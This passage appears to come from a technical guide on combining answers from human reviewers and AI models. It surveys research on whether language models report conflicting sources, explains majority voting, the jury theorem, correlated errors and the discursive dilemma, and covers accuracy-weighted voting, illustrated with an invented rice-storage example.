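The questions come from two collections of fact-checked claims, one about climate and the other about health, mainly COVID-19. For claims with evidence both for and against them, annotators confirmed that the evidence really conflicted, wrote questions that would bring out the conflict, listed the answers and marked which pairs were incompatible. Of the 269 questions with conflicting answers, 180 can be answered yes or no, and the other 89 are open questions such as how much global temperature has risen. Each comes with an average of 5.6 passages of about 250 words. A separate reviewer checked 40 questions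 and agreed with 93 percent of the answers and 92 percent of the marked conflicts.

A model reads the passages and writes a short answer, *y*. Another model, o4-mini, splits *y* into distinct answers and lists the pairs that *y* presents as conflicting. Let *C* be the conflicting pairs that the annotators marked and *Ĉ* the pairs in the model's answer. The two scores for each question are:

- Recall = (number of pairs in *C* that *y* presents as conflicting) / |*C*|
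- Precision = (number of pairs in *Ĉ* that really conflict in the passages) / |*Ĉ*|

Suppose a model summarises the rice replies and reports two conflicts, one about the time limit and one about whether to cool the rice quickly. Only one of these is real, so the model's precision is 1/2. The replies contain no other real conflict, so its recall is 1/1.

Nachshoni and colleagues tested eight models in May 2025, first asking them only to answer the question and then also asking them to indicate any conflicts. The table gives their average scores, in percent, on the questions with conflicting answers.

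| Model | Recall, plain | Recall, with instruction | Precision, plain | Precision, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 65.4 | 85.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.7 | 62.2 | 82.5 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5 | 70.9 | 83.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 79.0 |
| o3 | 67.8 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 79.7 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.6 | 64.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 |
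| Qwen3-235B | 50.3 | 59.3 | 85.3 | 83.8 |

Without the instruction, the models reported 37.8 to 67.8 percent of the conflicts. The instruction raised that share by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points, usually with little loss of precision. The conflicts they reported were usually real, so their main fault was leaving conflicts out.

Questions with a mixture of conflicting and compatible answers were the hardest. On these, average recall rose only from 46.0 to 53.3 percent, and the margins of error are nearly 6 points each way, so the true gain could be small. On open questions where all the answers conflicted, recall rose from 53.1 to 72.9 percent. The rice replies are a mixed case because they contain two incompatible time limits among several compatible pieces of advice.

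An annotator also examined 160 plain responses from four of the models and found errors in half of them. The table lists the main types of error, each with an invented example about the rice.

| Error | Share of errors | Example from NatConfQA | Rice equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses one answer | 42% | Sources disagree on whether Antarctica is gaining or losing ice, but the model reports only a gain | "Rice keeps for one day." |
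| Generalises | 17% | Estimates of warming of 0.45°C and 0.8°C become a range | "Rice keeps for one to four days." |
| Invents a reconciliation | 13% | The model assigns 0.45°C to the years before 1945 and 0.8°C to those after | "White rice keeps for one day and brown rice for four." |
| Refrains from answering | 5% | Asked how fast Greenland is losing ice, the model replies that it is a large landmass covered in ice | "Rice is a common leftover." |

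The invented reconciliation is probably the most harmful, because it looks like a careful answer. A user who gets a range may at least suspect that the sources differ, and one who gets no answer can look elsewhere.

These results may not carry over fully to respondents' answers, because the models were reading passages from Wikipedia and scientific abstracts, whereas people's replies are usually shorter and leave out more context. The automatic scoring is also imperfect. When a person judged 120 responses from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models had a recall of only 46.7 percent without the instruction. The instruction still clearly helped, raising recall to 73.4 percent for o3 and 80.0 percent for Gemini.

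### Results from newer models

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a simpler task. Each model received one claim and several documents, and judged separately whether each document supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The claim counted as conflicted if at least one document supported it and at least one contradicted it. Over 2,293 examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini each found 90 percent of the conflicts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 found 92 percent. All three correctly classified at least 95 percent of the examples without a conflict.

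The last figure makes the models look better than they are, because many of the examples without a conflict paired a supporting document with random documents on other topics. On controversial questions with real search results, the false-alarm rates were roughly 16 percent for Gemini, 14 percent for GPT and 29 percent for Claude, based on only 79 examples. Some apparent errors were correct judgements. Liu and colleagues checked 50 of Gemini's errors and found that 28 came from faulty labels in the data and another 11 involved documents that contradicted themselves.

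Models are much better at finding a conflict when asked about a particular claim than at mentioning it unprompted in a report. Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports from conflicting search results. With no special instruction, between 51 and 54 percent of the claims in the reports were supported by some of the documents and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge and to mention disagreements lowered this by only one or two points for two of the models, and raised it for the third. This may be partly because the measure can penalise a fair report that gives each side's claim in its own sentence. When combining answers, it seems safer to check each claim individually before anyone drafts the response.

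### What each type of conflict calls for

Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the sources differ. They collected 458 search queries with their results. Two annotators labeled each query independently, and a third checked the labels. Their five types, the first of which is "no conflict", also work for respondents' answers. The rice examples below are invented wherever the reviewers didn't supply one.

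| Type | Appropriate response | Rice case |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Give the answer directly, without hedging | "One day" and "up to 24 hours" |
| Complementary information | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate | Cool it quickly, and reheat it only once |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Describe the disagreement neutrally | Two reviewers accept different levels of risk |
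| Outdated information | Prefer the newer answer, and perhaps mention the older one | A reviewer cites guidance that an agency has since replaced |
| Misinformation | Disregard the inaccurate answer | A reviewer wrongly reports that the British agency allows four days |

Telling these apart often requires information that the answers do not contain. The reviewer's "four days" could be an opinion, an old rule or a misquotation. Unlike search results, which come with an address and often a date, human answers may not identify their source, so a developer who wants to use these types should ask respondents for it.

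Even with the full documents, the five models that Cattan and colleagues tested identified the right type only 53 to 65 percent of the time. People can be much more consistent. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used the same five types for a benchmark of 736 examples, and its human reviewers agreed on the type in 95 percent of cases, and in 83 percent of a separate set of training examples.

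Models do considerably better when they first predict the type of conflict or are given it. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled conflicting opinions appropriately in only 36.2 percent of cases, often giving only one side or heavily favouring it. This rose to 73.3 percent when the model had to predict the type first, and to 87.9 percent when Cattan and colleagues supplied the correct type.

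### The cost of false alarms

Asking a model to look for conflicts can make its answers worse when there are none. In the same experiment, having Gemini predict the conflict type before answering lowered its rate of appropriate responses on queries without a conflict from 78.4 to 74.7 percent. Doing both in one step lowered it to 71.0 percent. A common fault on these queries was unnecessary hedging, such as mentioning alternatives to an answer that nobody disputed.

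Nachshoni and colleagues found a similar drawback when they tested four models on the questions without conflicting answers. Their score combined the precision and recall of the answers themselves. The instruction to indicate conflicts lowered this score by 5.5 points for DeepSeek-R1, but by no more than 1.2 points for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o3. For most of the models, this drop was much smaller than the gain on the questions with conflicting answers.

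When conflicts are rare, many of those reported by even a fairly accurate detector are likely to be mistakes. Semnani and colleagues ran a detection system on 700 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia. It flagged 44 as contradicting something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and people confirmed 23. The 21 false alarms were only about 3 percent of the facts without a confirmed contradiction, but nearly half of all the flags. A developer whose respondents seldom disagree should therefore have a person check reported conflicts before they affect the response.

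### What to do with a detected conflict

Refusing to answer whenever sources disagree is a poor policy because, as Mishra and colleagues observe, many disagreements still allow a properly limited answer. The first step is to clarify the question. The developer could ask the rice reviewers which country's advice they used and when they started counting. If the replies show that the reviewers were answering different questions, there may be no conflict to resolve. If the user's wording is the problem, the system can ask the user instead, although some users will leave without replying.

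If the answers hold under different conditions, the response can state each answer with its condition. For the rice, it might give the official advice for promptly cooled rice, which is to eat it within 24 hours in Britain and within three to four days in the United States. The conditions have to come from the respondents or a reliable source. Otherwise the response makes the same error as with the white and brown rice, inventing a reconciliation.

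A simple check is to add the condition to each claim and test the pair again. "The British agency advises 24 hours" and "the American agency allows three to four days" are both true, so they no longer contradict each other. But splitting by country only settles what the official advice is. A user who wants to know whether three-day-old rice is safe still has two conflicting official answers.

Splitting the question by country also leaves fewer votes for each version. Suppose reviewers A, B and E followed British advice, while C and D followed American advice. Each group is unanimous, but one has only three members and the other two. If the developer requires a quorum of five for each country, both results are null, even though the original question had enough replies. The developer can recruit more reviewers from each country, or present the two limits as official advice and cite the agencies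 instead of the votes.

If neither clarification nor adding a condition resolves the conflict, the conflicting claims become competing options in the vote, and each reviewer can support only one of them. Compatible claims are counted separately, so "Cool it quickly" keeps its two votes whichever time limit wins.

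## Majority voting, when it works and when it fails

Of the five rice reviewers who named a duration, three said one day and two said four days. The simplest rule is to return the answer with more votes. How far the developer should trust that answer depends on how often each reviewer is right and whether the reviewers tend to be wrong on the same questions. When a response contains several connected claims, the majorities on those claims can also contradict one another.

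### Plurality, majority and supermajority

With *n* people in the denominator, a majority takes more than *n*/2 votes and a supermajority at least *Tn*, where *T* is the required share. Flater gives three-fifths, two-thirds and three-quarters as examples of *T*. Because votes are whole numbers, different thresholds often come to the same thing in a small group:

| People in the denominator | Votes for a majority | Votes for two-thirds | Votes for three-quarters |
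|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

In groups of three, four or six, a two-thirds rule is no stricter than a majority rule.

A plurality can mislead because similar options split the vote. Suppose seven reviewers say how long to keep the rice: three say one day, two say three days and two say four. "One day" has a plurality, yet four of the seven would keep the rice for at least three days. Votes cannot split this way when there are only two options, the case that the basic theory of majority voting covers.

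### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 how a group can be more reliable than any of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form of his theorem, which concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each person has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and people's errors are independent, so whether one person is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 1.

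With three people, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are. The second case has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because any one of the three may be the person who errs. For *p* = 0.7:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

With five people, the majority is right if five, four or three of them are:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

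If people answer independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time with three people and 83.7 percent of the time with five.

Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove that the improvement continues. Two extra people can change the result only if the original group was one vote away from a different outcome. If the original majority was right by one vote, the newcomers overturn it only when both are wrong. If it was wrong by one vote, they correct it only when both are right. Corrections are more likely than reversals when *p* is above one half. For a group of *n* = 2*m* + 1 people, the net gain from adding two more is

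C(*n*, *m*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*m*+1) × (2*p* − 1)

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* people from *n*. At *p* = 0.7, going from one person to three adds 8.4 percentage points, going from three to five adds 5.3, and going from five to seven adds 3.7.

| Group size | Majority right, *p* = 0.6 | Majority right, *p* = 0.7 | Majority right, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
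| 3 | 64.8% | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 87.4% | 12.6% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 90.1% | 9.9% |

Majority voting takes many votes to become reliable when people are only slightly better than chance. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, uses a standard bound to estimate that about 1,400 votes would bring the error rate down to one in a thousand if each person is right 55% of the time (*p* = 0.55). By the same bound, 87 votes are enough at *p* = 0.7.

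With more than two options, the right answer can win even if most people are wrong. Suppose 40 percent of people would choose it and 20 percent would choose each of three wrong answers. In a large group, the right answer will rarely get a majority but will almost certainly get a plurality. If all the wrong votes went to a single option, the right answer would lose.

The theorem does not give the value of *p*, and people are seldom equally accurate. Braylan and colleagues note that unweighted voting works well when most people are accurate and their accuracy is similar, but can do badly when accuracy varies widely, and that weighting may then help.

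### What one particular vote is worth

The 83.7 percent for five people is an average over all the ways they might vote. A developer who has seen the actual votes can estimate more precisely how likely the majority is to be right. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and the theorem's other assumptions hold, the odds that the majority is right are [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^*d*, where *d* is the winner's margin in votes. For a given margin, the size of the group doesn't matter.

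For the rice reviewers, who voted three to two, *d* is 1. If each is right 70 percent of the time, the odds in favour of "one day" are 7 to 3, a 70 percent chance. A single reviewer would have given the developer the same odds, because the other four votes cancel out. A vote of five to none would have given 98.6 percent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a similar example with 14 voters. Their majority is right 93.8 percent of the time on average, but only 84.5 percent when the vote is eight to six.

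A split vote still doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. Sasahara and colleagues calculate the probability that a group of independent, equally accurate people will cast at least two votes for each side. By their formula, it is about two-thirds for seven people who are each 70 percent accurate. For twenty people who are each 90 percent accurate, it is 61 percent, although the majority is then right more than 99.999 percent of the time. As a group grows, a correct majority and a visible split both become nearly certain. If each person is less than 80 percent accurate, the split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. At 70 percent accuracy, this first happens with 14 people. A system that shows users the votes should therefore tell them how much disagreement to expect.

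### Even groups and coin tosses

Even-numbered groups can tie. Flater observes that election law may settle a tie by tossing a coin, since somebody has to fill the office. If a developer does the same with four reviewers, the fourth adds nothing. At *p* = 0.7, the probability of a right answer is the chance that four or three are right, plus half the chance of a tie:

0.7⁴ + 4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + ½ × 6 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.240 + 0.412 + 0.132 = 0.784

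This is exactly the figure for three people. The fourth vote matters only when it turns a two-to-one result into a tie. The probability that the first three were right by two to one and the fourth person is wrong is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). The probability that the first three were wrong by two to one and the fourth is right is 3*p*(1 − *p*)² × *p*. Both equal 3*p*²(1 − *p*)². Breaking these ties with a fair coin makes half of the right results wrong and half of the wrong results right, so the two effects cancel. Sasahara and colleagues state the general rule that, when a fair coin breaks ties, any even-sized group does exactly as well as a group with one person fewer.

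The fourth reviewer helps if the developer leaves ties unbroken. Four people at *p* = 0.7 have a correct majority 65.2 percent of the time, a tie 26.5 percent of the time and a wrong majority 8.4 percent of the time. Three people have a wrong majority 21.6 percent of the time. When the four produce a majority, it is right 88.6 percent of the time. Breaking ties with a coin toss removes this advantage, so a system that can report a tie usually should.

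### When most people are wrong

The theorem also implies that when *p* is below one half, every extra pair of people makes the majority less reliable, because the last factor in the formula for adding two people, 2*p* − 1, is negative. If each person is right 30 percent of the time, three people have a correct majority 21.6 percent of the time and nine have one 9.9 percent of the time. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches zero. The question about Pennsylvania's capital is an example, since most people choose Philadelphia.

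A developer cannot tell from the votes alone whether the voters are usually right or usually wrong. As Sasahara and colleagues point out, a group splits in the same proportions whether its members are right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*. For example, people who are right 30 percent of the time agree with each other exactly as often as people who are right 70 percent of the time. To tell the two groups apart, a developer needs some questions with known answers.

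A good average score on those questions is not enough either, because people may be accurate on some and no better than guessing on others. Sasahara and colleagues compare two cases, each with 14 voters and an average accuracy of 70 percent. If the voters are 70 percent accurate on every question, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time. If they are 89 percent accurate on half of the questions and 51 percent accurate on the rest, the majority is right only 76.5 percent of the time.

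### When respondents make the same mistakes

Independence is hard to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that voting in secret doesn't guarantee it. People who never communicate may still have read the same misleading evidence or learned the same faulty method, so if one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

The usual measure of this is the correlation *r* between whether one person is right and whether another is. It is 0 for independent people and 1 for people who are always right or wrong together. Among *n* independent people, the share of right votes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If every pair has correlation *r*, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large. The group's vote share is then only as stable as that of a smaller independent group, whose size is the *effective number of respondents*:

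*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For seven people with *r* = 0.3, *n*ₑ is 7/2.8, or 2.5. Adding more people soon makes little difference because *n*ₑ cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is about 3.3 here. *Odds Law* gives the example of a committee of a thousand with *r* = 0.1, which is worth about ten independent voters. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that sources with related errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

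*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the effective number to approximate how often the majority is right:

Φ( (*p* − ½) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ₑ) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under a bell curve up to a given point. With *p* = 0.7, the majority of seven independent people is correct about 87 percent of the time. At *r* = 0.3, the approximation gives about 75 percent, only a little better than one person's 70 percent.

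The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, and groups with the same effective number can differ in accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues give an extreme example with three people. All three are right 50 percent of the time, exactly two are right 30 percent of the time, and all three are wrong the remaining 20 percent. Each person is right 70 percent of the time, and the correlation is about 0.52, so the three count as only about 1.5 people. Yet their majority is right 80 percent of the time, slightly more often than the majority of three independent people with the same individual accuracy. Most of their errors occur when all three are wrong, and the rest occur when only one person is wrong and the other two outvote that person.

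Bunched errors do the most harm in large groups, since more votes cannot correct a mistake that most people share. Suppose many reviewers rely on one website, which is right about four questions in five. Each reviewer is 85 percent accurate when the website is right and 10 percent accurate when it is wrong, for an average of 70 percent. As the group grows, its majority becomes nearly certain to match the website in being right or wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80 percent. *Odds Law* proves that, in general, the error rate of a very large group equals the probability that shared circumstances push its members' accuracy below one half.

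### Where shared errors come from

The rice vote was three to two for "one day". If A, B and E all used the same web page, as imagined earlier, and C and D each checked a separate source, counting sources instead of people would make it two to one for "four days". The developer should not make this change automatically, because several reviewers independently judging a page trustworthy is some evidence that it is. But it is still worth asking each reviewer for a source.

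Seeing earlier answers can have the same effect. Suppose three of seven reviewers copy a fourth. Those four matching votes are always a majority, so the group is right exactly as often as the reviewer they copied. At *p* = 0.7, its accuracy falls from 87.4 percent to 70 percent. Discussion is more complicated because it can also improve people's evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as reducing the differences between people while widening the range of information each person uses.

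A newer cause is respondents who paste the question into an AI model. This is most dangerous when the developer wants them to check a model's work. If the rice reviewers consult the model that produced the "four days" advice, or a similar one, they may all confirm the advice without checking it.

### How common AI-written answers are

The estimated share of workers who use AI to write their answers varies widely between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 US workers about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. It used records of keystrokes, pasting and switching between browser tabs to identify people who had probably written at least one answer with AI. They made up under 10 percent of workers on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with researchers, and over 80 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. All the workers had approval ratings above 98 percent,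 so a high rating offered little protection against AI-written answers.

Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions or distinguish people who had AI write an answer from people who had it tidy up their own. The difference matters for voting because only the first group necessarily takes its judgement from the model. Earlier studies they review gave estimates between these extremes. In one, 34 percent of participants in an online survey admitted to using AI, and in another, researchers estimated that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers had used it to summarise text.

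Simple countermeasures had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific workers not to use AI, they found no sign that any had. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, which reduced AI use but lowered the quality of the answers. They collected their data before AI agents that can operate a browser and fill in a survey unaided were generally available, so AI use may be more common now.

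*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed AI had written. Fourteen of those 44 cited high similarity between different workers' answers as one of the signs. Software that groups answers by meaning would count that similarity as agreement.

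Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much agreement rises when people see the same AI suggestions. They had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme, five to an excerpt, some unaided and others with labels suggested by a model. Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had picked, and all five chose 8 percent. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, all five chose 38 percent. Majorities adopted between 81 and 87 percent of the suggestions, depending on how they were shown.

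This experiment shows that agreement can rise several times over without any new evidence that the answers are right. It did not directly test secret pasting, because the interface gave everyone the same suggestions and people could reject them. Agreement might be even higher among workers who paste whole answers without reading them, and lower among those who consult different models.

Using different AI models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on judging how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The models' majority answer was right 72 percent of the time, about the same as the best single model,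 whereas Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may share fewer errors or different ones. If the same correlation held for seven reviewers who each pasted from a different model, their votes would be equivalent to about two independent votes. If all seven pasted the same answer from one model, their votes would be equivalent to one.

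Kohli also estimated that groups of ten people had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8. This may be too high, because Kohli drew the ten labels at random from each item's overall distribution, so the calculation could not show whether particular people tended to make the same mistakes.

A developer who has enough questions with known answers can calculate *r* for each pair of respondents in the same way. Sasahara and colleagues also suggest comparing how often the group splits with how often independent people of the same accuracy would split. In their simulations of 14 voters with *p* = 0.7, each side got at least two votes 95 percent of the time when voters were independent, but only 63 to 82.5 percent of the time when they were correlated. Easy questions also produce fewer splits, so the comparison has to allow for difficulty.

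### Majorities that contradict each other

Even independent and accurate respondents can produce an incoherent result when the developer counts votes on several connected claims. Suppose three new reviewers, X, Y and Z, must decide whether to withdraw the model's reply that rice keeps for four days. The developer withdraws a reply only if it states a falsehood and the falsehood matters to the user.

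| Reviewer | The reply states a falsehood | The falsehood matters to the user | The reply should be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | yes | yes | yes |
| Y | yes | no | no |
| Z | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent. Y thinks the limit is wrong but the difference is too small to matter, and Z thinks the limit is correct but an error about food safety would matter. Two of the three accept each premise, but two reject the conclusion. The majority view is therefore that the reply contains a falsehood that matters and should stay, which is contradictory under the developer's own policy. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

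No one can fix it by finding a cleverer way to count each claim separately. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when two or more people judge at least two independent claims and the combination of both:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible set of replies, as long as each person's own judgements are complete and consistent.
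- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who gave which reply.
- **Systematicity:** the result for each claim depends only on the judgements about that claim, and the rule treats all claims alike.
- **Rational output:** the group's judgements are complete (it accepts either each claim or its denial), consistent, and include everything that follows from them.

The example contains most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity mean that whether the group accepts a claim can depend only on how many people accept it. Here "the reply states a falsehood", "the falsehood matters" and "the reply should not be withdrawn" each have two supporters out of three, so the rule must accept all of them or none. Accepting all three leads to the contradiction above. Accepting none is also contradictory, because completeness then requires the group to accept their denials, and so to withdraw a reply that contains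 no falsehood, on a point that would not matter anyway.

The same argument applies to larger odd-sized groups. Adding one reviewer who answers yes to everything and one who answers no to everything gives each of the three statements one more supporter, so their totals stay equal. In an even-sized group, half might accept the first premise and half reject it. A rule that depends only on the number of supporters would then accept both the premise and its denial, or neither.

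### Voting on premises, conclusions or whole answers

Any workable procedure must give up one of these conditions. *Premise-first voting* takes a majority on each premise and derives the conclusion. It would withdraw the rice reply, although two of the three reviewers wanted to keep it. The group has a coherent reason for its decision, but the procedure gives up systematicity because it ignores the votes on the conclusion. The result can also depend on which claims the developer treats as premises. Reviewers also have a reason to misreport their views. If Y voted "no" on the first premise, the majority for it would disappear and the reply would stay, which is what Y wants.

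*Conclusion-first voting* counts only the votes on withdrawal and would keep the reply. It follows the majority's view of what to do but gives up completeness, since the group has no position on the premises, so the developer could not tell the model's engineers whether the reply was accurate.

The jury theorem's arithmetic can show which of the two makes fewer mistakes. Suppose three independent reviewers are each right 70 percent of the time on each premise, with errors on one premise unrelated to errors on the other. The chance of a correct decision about withdrawal depends on the facts:

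| The facts | Correct decision | Premise-first is right | Conclusion-first is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true | Withdraw | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one premise is true | Keep | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither premise is true | Keep | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Premise-first voting is much better at catching replies that should be withdrawn, and slightly worse at keeping the others. To recognise that a bad reply should be withdrawn, a reviewer must get both premises right, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Because this is below one half, the jury theorem implies that adding reviewers makes conclusion-first voting worse at catching bad replies. With seven reviewers, conclusion-first voting catches 47.8 percent of them, while premise-first voting catches 76.4 percent.

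Conclusion-first voting does better on good replies partly because some reviewer errors don't change the vote. If a reply is accurate but an error would have been serious, a reviewer who gets both premises wrong, judging it inaccurate but the error minor, still correctly votes to keep it. Premise-first voting is better for a developer who considers a missed food safety error worse than an unnecessary withdrawal.

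*Voting on whole answers* treats each reviewer's full set of judgements as one option and picks the most popular set. The winner is always consistent because at least one person holds that combination of views. But this method ignores partial agreement and often produces no winner. X, Y and Z gave three different whole answers, so each answer gets one vote. On the same assumptions as in the table, a fully correct answer gets at least two of the three votes 48.5 percent of the time, a partly or wholly wrong answer does so 25.0 percent of the time, and all three reviewers differ the remaining 26.5 percent. Premise-first voting gets both premises right 61.5 percent of the time. The gap between the two methods widens as answers contain more claims, because fewer people will match on every claim. Whole-answer voting also gives up systematicity, since the verdict on one claim can depend on how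 people judged the others.

A high threshold can also prevent the contradiction. If a statement needs the support of more than two-thirds of the reviewers, the three incompatible statements cannot all pass. If all three passed, fewer than a third of the reviewers would have rejected each one, so at least one reviewer would have accepted all three, which no consistent reviewer can do. A threshold of exactly two-thirds is not enough, as the example of X, Y and Z shows.

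The drawback is that the group may reach no decision. Suppose five of seven reviewers accept each premise, but only three accept both. Both premises pass with 71 percent, but withdrawing the reply gets three votes and keeping it gets four, so neither option passes. The developer would learn that the reply contains a falsehood that matters but have no verdict on whether to withdraw it.

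## Weighting respondents and requiring agreement across groups

A majority vote counts every reviewer equally, however well informed they are. A developer who knows how often each reviewer is right can do better by giving more weight to the more accurate ones. But the reviewers with the most weight may share a viewpoint or a mistake, so some systems also require support from people who usually disagree with each other.

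### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose a question has two possible answers, both equally likely beforehand, and people's errors are independent. If someone is right with probability *p* whichever answer is correct, the best weight for their vote is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The developer adds up the weights on each side and returns the answer with the larger total.

The formula follows from how much each vote should change the odds. Someone who is right 90 percent of the time votes "yes" nine times as often when "yes" is correct as when it is wrong, so their "yes" multiplies the odds of that answer by 9. Because errors are independent, the developer can multiply different people's factors, or add their logarithms. The answer with the larger total is more probable given the votes, so no other way of counting them can be right more often. If one answer was more likely from the start,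 the developer adds the logarithm of its starting odds to its total.

| Accuracy | Effect on the odds | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 1 | 0 |
| 60% | × 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 70% | × 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 80% | × 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | × 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | × 99 | 4.60 |

A person who is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20. Five people who are each right 60 percent of the time have a combined weight of 2.03, and six have 2.43, so the first person outweighs five of them but not six. If all five disagree with the first person, that person has a 54 percent chance of being right. A sixth opponent lowers this to 44 percent.

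Weights could reverse the result of the rice vote. Suppose A, B and E are each right about food safety 60 percent of the time, C 80 percent and D 70 percent. The weights for "one day" then total 1.22 and those for "four days" total 2.23, so "four days" wins with odds of about 2.8 to 1, even though it lost the unweighted vote three to two.

Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no". Someone who is always right gets an infinite weight and outvotes everyone else, which is dangerous if their record covers only ten test questions. Nine right answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy of about 60 to 98 percent (a standard 95 percent interval), which corresponds to a weight between 0.4 and 4.0. With 90 right out of 100, the weight lies between about 1.6 and 2.8. A simple safeguard is to add one imaginary right answer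 and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's record. A perfect score on ten questions then gives a weight of 2.40.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers often have no answer key for scoring respondents, because they are asking people in order to get one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the answers and each person's accuracy together. It starts with a rough guess at the answers, uses that guess to estimate how accurate each person is, and then weights the votes by accuracy to re-estimate the answers. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle, a procedure known as *expectation-maximisation*.

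The method gives each person a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often they choose each answer for each true category. This holds more information than a single accuracy figure. For example, it shows that a cautious reviewer who calls nearly every reply unsafe catches most of the bad replies but also rejects many good ones.

In the following invented example, four new reviewers, H, J, K and L, judge whether each of five replies about food from an AI model is safe.

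| Reply | H | J | K | L | Chance it is safe, from vote shares | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | safe | safe | unsafe | safe | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | unsafe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe | 50% | 80% |

One round works like this:

1. Use the vote shares as a first guess. They add up to 2.5 safe replies (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5), which leaves 2.5 unsafe ones.
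2. Estimate each matrix (the maximisation step). H called replies 1, 2 and 5 safe. Those three contain 2.0 of the 2.5 safe replies, so H recognises a safe reply 80 percent of the time. They also contain 1.0 of the 2.5 unsafe replies, so H calls an unsafe reply safe 40 percent of the time.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the chance that each reply is safe (the expectation step).

| If the reply is really | H or J says "safe" | H or J says "unsafe" | K or L says "safe" | K or L says "unsafe" |
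|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Unsafe | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

K and L say "safe" equally often whether or not the reply is safe, so their votes no longer affect the result. For reply 5, which was tied, the votes of H and J give odds of (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.4), or 4 to 1, in favour of "safe", which is an 80 percent chance. A second round raises that chance to about 96 percent.

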